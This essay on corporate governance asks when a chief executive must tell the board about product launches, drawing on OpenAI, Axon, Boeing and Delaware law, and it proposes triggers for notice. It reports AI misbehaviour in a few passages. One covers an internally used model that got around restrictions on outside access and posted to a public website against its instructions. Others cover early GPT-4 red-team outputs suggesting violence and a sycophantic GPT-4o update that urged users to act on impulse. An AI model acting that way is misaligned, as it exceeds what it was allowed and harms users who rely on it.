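Directors who mostly monitored management felt less well informed, even when they worked in the same industry as the company and should have found it easiest to understand what management told them. This weakens the argument that monitors feel uninformed only because they don't understand the business.

The survey fits the theory but can't show which way the influence runs. A chief executive may share more with the directors whose advice he wants, or he may ask for advice from directors who already know a lot. Adams also warns that surveys measure what people believe, which may differ from what they do. The average score for having enough information was 4.8 out of 6, but directors could not take into account information they didn't know existed. An OpenAI director who answered the question on 29 November 2022 could not have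 marked management down for not mentioning ChatGPT, which launched the next day.

Adams also describes less direct evidence. Schmidt found in 2008 that when a company was likely to need advice, its takeovers did better if its directors had social ties to the chief executive. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas found that companies that are hard for outsiders to understand tended to perform worse when they added outside directors. Both findings are about financial results, which were not the main concern of OpenAI's board.

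Shivon Zilis's case does not fit the theory well. Altman told the jury that he had valued her advice, so on this theory he should have kept her informed, but she says she too had no notice of ChatGPT. A single case proves little, but it suggests that OpenAI could not have solved the problem just by choosing directors whom Altman liked to consult.

Friendlier directors would also be a strange remedy for a board that had to be able to dismiss the chief executive. Requiring him to tell the board about certain launches deals with the incentive more directly, because it leaves him no choice. He could still write the notice so vaguely that no director asks about it.

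### A warning from outside the company

In late 2022 an OpenAI director heard about GPT-4 from Nathan Labenz, an outsider whose firm was an OpenAI customer. Labenz had gotten early access to the model that August, about seven months before its release, and then joined the red team, OpenAI's group of roughly 30 adversarial testers. By his own account he spent two months testing it, working 80 hours a week without pay.

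The early version of GPT-4 would help with almost any request. When Labenz played an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. OpenAI later gave the testers a version that it expected to refuse dangerous requests, but that version did not refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible. He still supported releasing GPT-4 because he thought it would do far more good than harm. He worried mainly that OpenAI would not be able to control the next, more powerful model. He asked whether GPT-4 had to meet any conditions before release, but OpenAI would not tell him. Friends in AI safety research suggested that he talk to the board.

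The director Labenz spoke to had seen a demonstration and heard that the model was strong, but had not used it, though she was confident she could get access if she wanted it. Whoever gives a demonstration chooses the examples, so it could easily leave out the behaviour that worried Labenz. Another tester then told OpenAI about Labenz's conversations, and the company removed Labenz from the red team for talking to outsiders. When the director looked into his warning, OpenAI's staff told her not to trust him. She thanked him, mentioned his reported "indiscretions" and said she would deal with the matter in-house.

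Labenz's warning reached a director months before GPT-4's release. But she checked it with OpenAI, the organisation he was criticising, whose staff had just removed him. She may have pursued it afterwards, but he would have had no way of knowing.

The director's caution was reasonable, because she could not easily tell whether Labenz was a careful tester or an excitable one, and he had discussed an unreleased product with outsiders. He had seen only part of OpenAI's safety work. He later wrote that ChatGPT's controls were far more effective than those he had tested, and that he would probably have worked less hard if he had known about a study of GPT-4 with Microsoft's researchers. She could have learned more by using the model for an afternoon, or by asking someone outside the red-team project to repeat a few of his tests. Labenz thinks a director who didn't bother to try GPT-4 was partly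 to blame, but says Altman should have made clear how much attention it needed.

Even Labenz, an unusually persistent source, could not have told the board about a launch in advance, because OpenAI told the red team nothing about its plans or dates. He knew a great deal about GPT-4 and had warned about it, but the ChatGPT that OpenAI launched a few weeks after his removal ran on GPT-3.5.

The story depends on his word, and he does not name the director. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that later interviewed him, notes that he rushed out his account on 22 November 2023. That was five days after Altman's dismissal, when any suggestion that the board knew too little was likely to attract attention.

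### Hearing in time and being ignored

A warning that reaches the right people in time can still have no effect. Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a panel of 12 outside experts called the AI Ethics Board. Its members could advise Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, but unlike a board of directors, they could not forbid a product or dismiss him.

In 2021 Axon told these advisers about a plan to put Tasers on police drones so that an officer might use the drone instead of a gun, according to the Policing Project (2023), a centre at New York University that staffed the panel. The advisers studied the plan for more than a year and worked out safeguards for a trial, but in May 2022 they voted 8–4 against even the trial. Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the panel, told The Record (*Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s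 school*) that the advisers never had a chance to explain their reasons to Smith.

In late May a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. On Thursday 2 June Axon announced that it had formally begun developing a Taser drone as part of a plan to stop mass shooters in under 60 seconds. Axon's ethics board had never considered putting such drones in schools. Its members had heard about the announcement only that week, according to Associated Press reports carried in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. They begged the company not to make the announcement and wrote a unanimous statement of concern, which Axon posted on Twitter shortly after announcing the drone. Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June, and Axon paused the project the same day.

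Smith denied that he had ignored his advisers. "People can have debates and disagree," he said, adding that Axon had not launched a product and that he wanted a public discussion while people still felt the shock of Uvalde. He had a point, because he was free to reject the panel's advice, and publishing its objections suggests that he was not trying to suppress them. But Friedman told The Markup for *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that the panel's operating principles required Axon to consult it before going public. If so, Smith still had to consult the panel. The advisers had a few days' notice, which was enough time to object but not to study a plan so different from the one they had spent a year on.

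The nine acknowledged that Axon had rejected their advice before. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they objected to the surveillance the new plan would need and to Axon's failure to consult them as it had committed to do. Axon paused the plan only after they resigned publicly, so the bad publicity may have influenced the company more than their arguments did. But in 2023 Axon described robots with less-lethal weapons as a long-term opportunity and bought a drone maker. By then it had set up a new advisory council led by one of its own executive vice presidents, The Markup reported. Axon's *Connected for Safety* (2026) still calls the council independent.

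Directors are harder to ignore than advisers because they can dismiss the chief executive. But dismissal is a drastic response to a single launch, so directors, like advisers, usually have to rely on persuasion. If OpenAI's outside directors had heard about ChatGPT two days beforehand, they could have objected, but they would have had very little time to find out whether their objections were sound.

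## When may a chief executive launch without telling the board?

The chief executive of a Delaware company may usually launch a product without telling the board, unless the company's own rules or a request from the directors require it. Delaware law applies because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated there, as are many large American companies. No Delaware statute entitles directors to hear about each new product. But directors must honestly try to set up reporting on the company's central risks, and executives may not mislead them. On the public evidence, Sam Altman probably broke no law by launching ChatGPT without telling the board. The India test is harder to judge because it is unclear what he knew about it.

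### Delegated authority

The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires a company's business to be "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors" (subsection (a)). The words "under the direction of" let directors leave the work to executives and supervise them. A separate section lets each company define its officers' duties in its bylaws or in a board resolution. The law requires a board vote for some decisions, such as a merger or an issue of new shares, but not for product launches.

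Whether a chief executive may launch a product without telling the board therefore depends mostly on the company's own documents. Suppose the board of Larkfield, the invented company with the legal app for tenants, has authorised its chief executive to release products "in the ordinary course of business". The chief executive may then launch the app on 1 June without telling the directors. If the resolution also requires ten days' notice to every director, launching without that notice breaches the board's instructions, even if the app works perfectly. No rule of this kind from OpenAI in 2022 has become public.

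Courts seldom interfere with how a board divides this work. Delaware's official guide, *The Delaware Way*, describes deference to loyal and careful directors as the state's general approach. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Laster (2026) writes in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, a Delaware Court of Chancery ruling, that deciding how much information to gather is itself a business judgment. A board can lawfully choose to hear about launches only afterwards, if its members honestly think this is best for the company.

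The same framework covers nonprofits, with some differences. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors of a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals, but that courts judge their decisions by ordinary corporate standards. OpenAI's board could therefore delegate launches as freely as Boeing's could, as long as it kept the mission in mind. A nonprofit like OpenAI's also has no shareholders who can sue on its behalf, so that job falls mainly to the state's attorney general, who also oversees many other charities.

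### The right to ask and the duty to tell

Section 220(d) gives directors a right to inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to their position. The law firm Morris James describes this access as "virtually unfettered" and at least equal to that of other board members. Duane Morris' *Director Access to Corporate Books and Records* reports that the Court of Chancery affirmed the principle in 2019, in a case brought by John Schnatter, the founder of Papa John's, who was then still a director. The right has limits, and after a 2016 ruling on which communications count as company records, Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information* advised directors to ask for what they really need, because a demand for "all communications" might take in everyday exchanges about ordinary business.

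A director's right to inspect records covers requests like Helen Toner's for documents on the GPT-4 approvals. The director who heard about the India test could also have asked for whatever OpenAI held on it, though not for Microsoft's internal records. Management might have objected that most of the work took place in the for-profit companies, whose records did not belong to the nonprofit. That objection would have been awkward to make, because the board controlled those companies. But the right helps only directors who know what to look for, and directors who had never heard of ChatGPT could not have asked for records about it.

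Executives have a duty to inform the board. Under agency law, someone who acts for another person must pass on facts that the other person would want to know and that are material to the work. Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009) that officers owe the company the same duties of loyalty and care as directors. In January 2023, in a lawsuit over the fast-food company McDonald's, the Court of Chancery ruled that these duties include reporting upward any red flags, which are signs that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious damage.

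A chief executive does not have to report everything to the board. If he sincerely thinks a launch is trivial, he has a good defence, even if he is wrong. His defence is much weaker if the directors have asked to hear about launches, because he then knows they care. If he knowingly tells them something false, he is disloyal to the company whether or not anyone asked. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers report. If Altman gave the board wrong information about the GPT-4 approvals, the directors who believed him would face little risk of liability unless they had reason to doubt him.

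A dispute at Market Basket, a family-owned chain of 90 supermarkets in New England, shows what a board can do about a chief executive who tells it too little. Arthur T. Demoulas ran the business profitably for nearly two decades but saw little need for oversight. "There's only one boss in the company," he told the directors in 2012. He gave the board an annual budget only until the company repaid a loan that required one. The directors were frustrated to learn of new property purchases at the same time as the public. Laster thought the timing was probably due to worry about rival bidders, and the finance chief had given the board some general figures on spending.

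In August 2024 the directors asked Demoulas for several things, including budgets and a succession plan, but he did little in response. They suspended him in 2025 after hearing rumours that his allies were preparing a walkout, and later dismissed him. Laster upheld both decisions, though he accepted that Demoulas was a good operator. Laster did not have to decide whether Demoulas had broken a legal duty to inform the board, because the directors needed only an honest and rational belief that he threatened the company. OpenAI's directors had similar freedom in November 2023. They could dismiss Altman for withholding information from them even if no law had required him to tell them about any launch.

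### The oversight duty

Delaware's best-known cases about uninformed boards concern the directors' own failure to stay informed, so the directors are the main defendants. If someone had sued over ChatGPT's launch on this theory, Toner and Tasha McCauley would have had to defend themselves for not knowing about it.

The duty is named after Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million after prosecutors charged it over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. The directors knew in general terms about the contracts with doctors, and experts had told them the contracts were lawful but open to challenge. The directors apparently did not know the details that led to the charges. In 1996 the Court of Chancery approved a modest settlement because it considered the shareholders' case weak.

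The judge, William Allen, also explained that directors must try in good faith to set up a reporting system designed so that "appropriate information will come to [the board's] attention in a timely manner", as quoted by the lawyers Mentzel and Barney. Under Allen's standard, directors who fall short are liable only if there was an "utter failure" even to attempt such a system, or a sustained failure to oversee the company.

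The first part of that test decided an appeal over Blue Bell Creameries, a company that makes only ice cream. In early 2015 its products caused an outbreak of the bacterium listeria that killed three people. Blue Bell recalled everything, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workers. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) recounts the shareholder's complaint, which alleged that management had received five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014, but that the board heard about none of them. In September 2014 the board did hear that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. The directors met on 19 February 2015, six days after Texas officials had notified the company of positive tests, and nobody raised the subject. The first recall came four days later, and the board first discussed the problem two days after that.

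A lower court dismissed the claim against the directors, reasoning that the shareholder was complaining about how well Blue Bell's monitoring had worked. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the dismissal. Inspectors and laboratories were testing the plants, but the board had no food-safety committee, no regular time for the subject and no rule that management send it safety reports. The court assumed the facts in the complaint were true, as courts do at this stage, and let the case continue without deciding whether the directors had breached their duty.

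Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and that the audit committee, which dealt with risk in general, had never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX before regulators grounded it. A former director said the board had no tools to oversee safety. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) let the shareholders pursue claims that the board had no reporting system before the first crash and, as The D&O Diary (2021) summarises it, ignored red flags between the two crashes.

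Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's executives because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to decide for itself whether to sue the executives, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* explains. Because this reason was procedural, the ruling did not settle what the executives should have told the directors. Fortune (2021) gave the mistaken impression that Zurn dismissed the claims because the board, rather than the executives, was at fault.

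The directors settled the case for $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to create an independent safety committee of the board. Management was to tell the committee or the full board about significant safety incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable.

These reforms helped the directors when shareholders sued again. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 at 15,000 feet because workers at a Boeing factory had not replaced four bolts. Eight people had minor injuries. Zurn (2026) dismissed the claims in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. By then the board discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The directors had heard about inexperienced workers, defective parts and poor record-keeping, and about management's efforts to deal with these problems. The complaint did not show that they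 knew about failures to record the removal of parts, one of the lapses behind the accident, and the law did not require them to know everything.

The two rulings show how far the duty extends. Before the crashes, Boeing's board had no regular way to learn about aircraft safety. By 2024 it had several, and missing one fault was no longer a breach. A board meets its duty if it honestly tries to keep up with a central risk, even when it does not hear about a particular event. The launch of one product is usually that kind of event.

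### Why claims against directors usually fail

Shareholders rarely win oversight cases. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeats the courts' warning that an oversight claim is "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". The first obstacle is the board itself, which normally decides whether to bring the claim because the claim belongs to the company. To sue without the board's approval, shareholders must give detailed facts showing that at least half the directors could not decide impartially. In the Blue Bell case, the lower court dismissed a related claim against management because the shareholder needed eight such directors and had only seven. The Supreme Court counted an eighth, a former finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's family.

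Shareholders must also show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even extreme carelessness is not enough. If shareholders claim that directors ignored warnings, those warnings must have been serious and closely connected to the harm that followed. The shareholders in the 2026 Boeing case filled 95 pages with routine reports that they called red flags. Boeing's side replied that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and Zurn largely agreed. She dismissed the case with prejudice, so the shareholders cannot bring the same claims again, according to Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose law firm represented the defendants.

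The difference between legal risk and business risk is a further obstacle. Directors may not let the company break the law, but they have wide discretion over lawful risks, and no Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor those. Blue Bell had to satisfy food inspectors, and Boeing had to satisfy the aviation regulator, but in 2022 no comparable regulator had to approve a chatbot in the United States. The Deployment Safety Board, the review panel that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, was a private arrangement, so skipping its review broke a promise between the two companies but did not violate a statute.

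OpenAI's directors would probably have had a good defence anyway. AI safety was as central to OpenAI as food safety was to Blue Bell, but by Altman's account the directors had discussed release plans with him, and at least one asked for evidence of the panel's approvals. This looks like a flawed attempt at oversight, which is very different from no attempt.

### How much freedom should a chief executive have?

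Even when a launch is lawful, it may be a bad decision for the chief executive to make alone. The usual reasons for leaving it to the chief executive are speed, expertise and clear responsibility. Speed and expertise can also affect safety. A fix that stops a chatbot from giving harmful advice is itself a release, so delaying it can be dangerous. Part-time directors who try to repeat the engineers' work may ask for changes that make the product worse.

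The risk of a leak does not justify keeping the whole board uninformed, because a director who cannot keep a secret can be replaced. A chief executive might still reasonably worry that launch dates would leak, since outside directors have other jobs. In 2022, one of OpenAI's worked for Elon Musk's companies.

The strongest argument against launching without telling the board is that some releases are hard to undo. A company can take down a website, but it cannot get back copies of a model it has published for anyone to download. Even a product that can be withdrawn may do harm first, as when Blue Bell recalled its ice cream after people had fallen ill.

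The chief executive may also benefit from the launch he is judging. He gets much of the credit if the product succeeds, while other people bear part of any harm it causes. Even if he is honest, someone without the same interest should have a chance to ask questions. OpenAI's board had a duty to the mission and existed partly to ask those questions. It could not do so if the person it supervised decided alone which releases it heard about.

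Most arguments for letting a chief executive launch without telling the board are objections to requiring its approval. An email giving notice leaves the decision with the chief executive. Only two of the objections also apply to notice, which could leak or encourage directors to interfere. Directors who receive dozens of notices a month may also stop reading them. These are reasons to limit which launches the board hears about, but not to keep every launch from it.

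### Unlawful or merely unwise?

In these cases "unlawful" would mostly mean a breach of duty to the company, not a crime. The main possibilities are as follows.

| What the chief executive does | Likely position in Delaware | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Launches without telling the directors, when no rule or request requires notice and he thinks the launch is minor | Lawful | The board can adopt a rule or dismiss him |
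| Ignores a board resolution that requires notice | Breach of the board's instructions | The board can discipline or dismiss him |
| Deliberately withholds a serious warning sign | Probably a breach of duty | The company can sue him, if it can prove what he knew |
| Refuses a director's proper request for records | Unlawful | The director can ask the Court of Chancery for access |
| Knowingly gives the directors false information | Breach of loyalty | The company can sue him, and the board can dismiss him |

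ChatGPT appears to belong in the first row, since OpenAI expected little of it and nobody has produced a rule or an earlier request that covered it. The practical arguments for executive discretion also apply fairly well, because OpenAI could have taken the site down within hours and Altman had no obvious personal stake in a free experiment. He was unwise not to tell the board about a product for the general public, but given what he knew at the time, it was a small mistake.

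The India test belongs in one of two rows, depending on whether Altman knew about it. If he didn't, he had nothing to report, and the failure lay with whoever at OpenAI knew and did not tell him. If he knew that Microsoft was trying an unreleased model on the public without the joint review, this board would plainly have considered that material, and withholding it would probably have breached his duty as an officer. A court would still need proof that he withheld it deliberately or with extreme carelessness, and the company would have struggled to show a loss, since the known harm was a few bad conversations.

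The arguments for discretion do little to excuse silence about the test in India. Microsoft had already begun it, so telling the directors could not have delayed a launch by OpenAI or taken a decision away from OpenAI's engineers. Altman would also have had something of a conflict of interest, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and had good reason to avoid a quarrel. If he knew about the test, his silence was seriously unwise, even if no court would have held him liable.

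The director who reportedly heard about the test from an employee also had a duty to decide what to do about it. Until then, the outside directors could say that nobody had told them. Once a director knows that the company's main partner has skipped a safety review, deliberately ignoring the news would be closer to bad faith than never having heard it. The published accounts do not describe what that director did next.

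## Which releases should a board hear about first?

A board should hear first about releases that reach a new group of people, and about systems that have failed or skipped a safety review. Notices on those two grounds would have covered most of the disputed cases at OpenAI. A rule about new models alone would be simpler, but it could easily have missed ChatGPT. Delaware law mostly leaves the choice to each company, so directors who want notice have to write down what they want to hear about. Asking for notice of every release would work poorly, partly because people disagree about what a release is and partly because there are so many. In October 2026, OpenAI announced changes to ChatGPT on 14 days.

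### Where does a release begin?

The definition of a release as access for people outside the development team is hard to apply in borderline cases. ChatGPT was a new interface to a version of a model that outside developers had used for months, so OpenAI could say the model was already released. Microsoft could call its chatbot in India a test, because it ran in a few markets and the company had not announced it. OpenAI could also say that anything on Bing was Microsoft's product.

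Companies now routinely launch products to a limited group first. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record the launch on 29 September 2026 of "dots", AI agents that keep working towards a user's goal between conversations, each with its own computer in the cloud. OpenAI gradually gave some paying customers access, but individual subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK were excluded at first. A director told only at the worldwide launch would have heard after many people were already using the product.

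OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in stages. It gave them to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). American officials had asked for the limited start, and OpenAI told them who was taking part. The public got access on 9 July, though Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026) warned that access might take another 24 hours to reach everyone. Altman would not say what OpenAI had changed during its discussions with the government, according to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (2026). OpenAI could reasonably give either date as the release date, and the public may not have received quite the same system as the partners.

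A company can also give a model new tools without changing the model itself. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay for shopping or a hotel once the user has approved the purchase. The entry in OpenAI's *റിലീസ് കുറിപ്പുകൾ*, the Malayalam edition of its company-wide release notes, has the label "GA" ("generally available"), although only adult Pro subscribers in the United States could use Wallet. Fine-tuning raises a similar problem, because customers can change how an existing model behaves by training it further on their own examples, without the company releasing a new model.

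Updates to an existing model are the easiest releases to overlook. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent reasoning on two settings and accidentally did the same on a third, according to its *Model Release Notes*. It corrected the mistake 25 days later, on 4 February. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, within a week because its monitoring tools had detected more content that might break its rules. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's answers.

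A much larger failure came in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. In the log, OpenAI promised better problem-solving in science and mathematics and better timing in what the model chose to remember. But the new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, changed its instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

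The update did well in OpenAI's tests, and the few users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it went ahead because of the user trial, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It didn't announce the update prominently because it expected users to notice little difference. Afterwards it concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". That lesson is useful to engineers, but it doesn't help directors choose which launches to hear about.

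The last doubtful case is use inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model got around restrictions on its access to the outside world and submitted its work to a public website, although its instructions were to post only on Slack. OpenAI paused internal access after this and similar incidents. It then added new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access several weeks before it published the account. Several participants in a public programming contest had already copied the model's method, so the model had affected people outside OpenAI without a public release.

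### How two laws draw the line

Neither the European Union nor California had a law like this in 2022, but a board writing a rule today could borrow from both.

The EU's AI Act defines "placing on the market" as "the first making available" of an AI system or a general-purpose AI model in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Article 3*. Supplying it for commercial purposes counts even if it is "free of charge", so a research preview would not fall outside the definition just because it cost nothing.

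The word "first" is harder to apply. OpenAI's API customers already had GPT-3.5, so ChatGPT was not the first release of that model. But the Act covers systems as well as models, and a public chatbot is arguably a new system even when its model is old. On that reading, a launch like ChatGPT's would count. An update such as the one to GPT-4o fits less easily, because both the model and the chatbot had been on the market for some time.

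California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law applies only to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer deploys a model by making it "available to a third party". By that definition, and ignoring the computing threshold, OpenAI would have deployed GPT-4 when it shared the model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, months before Microsoft could have tried it on anyone in India.

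The law makes an exception when the "primary purpose" is "developing or evaluating" the model. OpenAI could have argued that Microsoft was evaluating GPT-4 in the summer, and Microsoft could have argued that its users in India were doing the same. A board should not copy this exception unchanged. Professional testers know they are using an unfinished system, whereas Deepa Gupta, who complained about the chatbot on Microsoft's support forum, apparently did not.

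SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a "substantially modified" version of a model. Large developers describe how they decide what is substantial in their own safety frameworks. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be subtle, so it would probably have decided no report was necessary.

California's law does not count a model that only employees use as deployed, because it has not reached a third party. But large developers must still review the risks before using a model "extensively internally", and must send the state summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months. OpenAI described its use of the long-horizon model as limited, so it might not have been "extensive" enough to require that review. Under the EU's Act, "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use" within the EU, so lawmakers in both places evidently thought that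 internal use could matter.

### Five triggers for notice

A trigger is a fact about a release that obliges management to tell the directors. Five seem worth considering:

- **New model.** The company is about to let people outside the development team use a model for the first time.
- **New audience.** People who could not use a system before will be able to.
- **New capability or tool.** The system will be able to take in, produce or do something that it could not before.
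- **New partner.** Another company will offer the system, or help to deliver it, for the first time.
- **Failed or skipped review.** The system has not passed a safety review that the company's own rules require.

The table applies these triggers literally. The two GPT-4 rows assume that the press reports about the Indian test and the missing approvals are correct.

| Release | New model | New audience | New capability or tool | New partner | Failed or skipped review |
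|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | No | Unknown |
| GPT-4 test in India, late 2022 | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | Yes |
| GPT-4 enhancements, late 2022 | Unclear | Unknown | Probably | No | Yes |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Unclear | No | No | No | No |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No sign of one |
| GPT-5.6 public release, July 2026 | No | Yes | No | Unclear | No sign of one |
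| Long-horizon model inside OpenAI | Yes | Yes, if staff count | Yes | No | Only once problems appeared |

The **new-model** trigger is the most obvious choice, and it works well for GPT-4 and GPT-5.6. It works less well for ChatGPT, because a chief executive who saw ChatGPT as only an interface to an existing model could have honestly followed the rule without telling the directors about the launch.

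The board could widen the trigger to any model that has had further training, which would cover both ChatGPT and the GPT-4o update. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so the directors would have received a notice about every ten weeks. But management would still decide which updates were major, and it might have left out the April 2025 update.

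The **new audience** trigger covers ChatGPT without requiring anyone to understand the system or predict its use. The public first got access to the chatbot on 30 November 2022, a change that was certain in advance even though the number of users was not. The trigger also covers the Indian test and both stages of GPT-5.6. A notice before 26 June would have given directors nearly two weeks to ask questions before GPT-5.6's public release, and a second notice could have described what had changed since the first. But the trigger doesn't work when the same people get a different system, as ChatGPT's users did in April 2025.

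The board can decide whether employees count as an audience. If it had counted them, the directors could have heard about the long-horizon model before staff began using it. But companies often try out new systems internally, so the board might limit the rule to models that can act on their own.

In these cases, the **new capability or tool** trigger adds little, because wherever it clearly applies, at least one other trigger does too. But these releases are a poor sample, since most were included because something went wrong or caused a dispute. ChatGPT Wallet is a better argument for the trigger. It let people's existing dots spend money, and a board with a duty to the mission might well want to hear about that before the release.

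A **new partner** trigger would have missed the Indian test that inspired it, because Microsoft was already OpenAI's partner. The trigger should cover any new use of the model by another company, whether or not that company is a new partner. OpenAI would also have to require Microsoft to report its plans. A notice about a partner might also alert the board to a conflict of interest. For example, OpenAI planned to offer GPT-5.6 Sol through the chip company Cerebras in July 2026, and Musk's lawyers had said that Altman held a stake in Cerebras.

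A failed or skipped review is the most serious reason to tell the board about a release, but an executive who skipped one has little incentive to report it. If only Altman could have notified the directors about the GPT-4 enhancements, they would probably have heard nothing or received the same wrong assurance he reportedly gave them. Whoever runs the review should therefore notify the directors directly.

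Even then, the directors would have heard nothing about the GPT-4o update, because it had passed its tests. The board could require notice of any reviewer objection that the company has not resolved. The directors would then have learned that some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". They might still have allowed the launch, because the objection was vague and they would have seen it next to good test results and satisfied users. But one of them might have asked what felt off, which would have given the testers a reason to look harder.

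Some failures appear only in use. OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed the long-horizon model's behaviour, so nobody could have reported a failed review in advance. OpenAI could still have notified the directors before internal use began, and again as soon as it paused that use.

### What one month would have sent to the directors

OpenAI's log for October 2026 has 19 different entries, one of them printed twice. They range from a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to a payment option for ChatGPT in Vietnam. On a broad reading of the triggers, 13 of the 19 would have gone to the directors.

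A narrower rule would leave six notices. It would count a new model only if the model had a new name or number. A new audience would count only if it included users of the free version or people who needed special approval. A new tool would count only if it let the system contact people or act on its own in a new way, and a partner would count only if it offered OpenAI's models to its own customers.

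| Trigger | Broad reading | Narrower rule | Entries on the broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 4 | 3 | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 in ordinary chats, GPT-Live-1.1, an update to GPT-6 Pro |
| New audience | 3 | 3 | GPT-6 and personal finance tools for free users, a programme for university laboratories |
| New capability or tool | 8 | 1 | Texts from dots, Apple email and calendars, slides, parallel agents, suggested messages, interactive answers, audio uploads, virtual clothes fitting |
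| New partner | 3 | 0 | A text-messaging provider, Apple's iCloud, a Vietnamese payment service |
| Failed or skipped review | Unknown | Unknown | The log does not cover reviews |
| Different entries in total | 13 | 6 | Some entries meet more than one trigger |

The remaining six entries on the broad reading concern things like usage limits, hidden chats and switching between accounts, and directors are unlikely to want advance notice of any of them. Several of the other classifications are open to argument. The ability to suggest a programmer's next message is new, for instance, but few boards would care about it.

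Reading the notices would take directors little time. OpenAI's outside directors reported spending about three hours a week on board work in 2022, or 13 hours a month. If each notice took five minutes to read, 13 notices a month would take 65 minutes, about 8 per cent of that time, and six would take half an hour.

October was also a fairly quiet month. September had 37 entries, which at the same rate would have produced about 25 notices under the broad reading. Sixteen of those entries appeared on 29 September. They included the launch of dots, which can work unattended on their own computers, and the news that OpenAI was again accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A director skimming past the subscription news could easily have missed the launch.

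The log also omits updates for business and university customers, which are in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, and updates for developers who use the API, which are published separately. Microsoft's products and internal trials don't belong in a ChatGPT log. More surprisingly, GPT-5.6 has no entry of its own on either 26 June or 9 July, although the 9 July entries include the retirement of group chats. If OpenAI forwarded only this log to its directors, they would receive many messages but could still miss one of the year's main releases.

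### Thresholds and short notices

The narrower rule cuts the number of notices by more than half, but it is a crude threshold. It requires a notice for GPT-Live-1.1, a voice model with more natural accents, because the model has a new version number, but not for the GPT-6 Pro update that lets several agents work on parts of a task at the same time. Many directors would probably rather have heard about the GPT-6 Pro update.

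Thresholds based on forecasts, such as whether management expects a launch to reach a million people in its first week, can miss important releases. OpenAI expected little of ChatGPT and thought its GPT-4o update would be subtle, so both launches would have fallen below such a threshold. A better test uses facts that people can check before the launch, such as whether sign-up is open to everyone or whether a reviewer still objects.

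Telling the board about every release is risky, because directors who get a message every two or three days, mostly about features like virtual clothes fitting, will learn to skim the messages. A chief executive who wanted to hide a difficult launch could announce it on a day like 29 September and truthfully say that the board had notice.

It would be more practical to send directors the six important notices separately and the other seven in a single monthly list. They would read the list after some of those features had launched, which seems acceptable for slides and audio uploads. The list would let them see what management had classed as minor and correct the rule if they disagreed.

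The separate notices can be short. Each needs to cover what is changing, who will be able to use it and when, which reviews are unfinished or disputed, and whether the company can withdraw it. For the GPT-4o update, the notice might have read: "On Thursday we start replacing GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a retrained version. It passed its tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers say its behaviour feels slightly off, but we plan to go ahead. We can restore the old version in about a day." A director could read that in under a minute and would know to ask about the expert testers' concerns.

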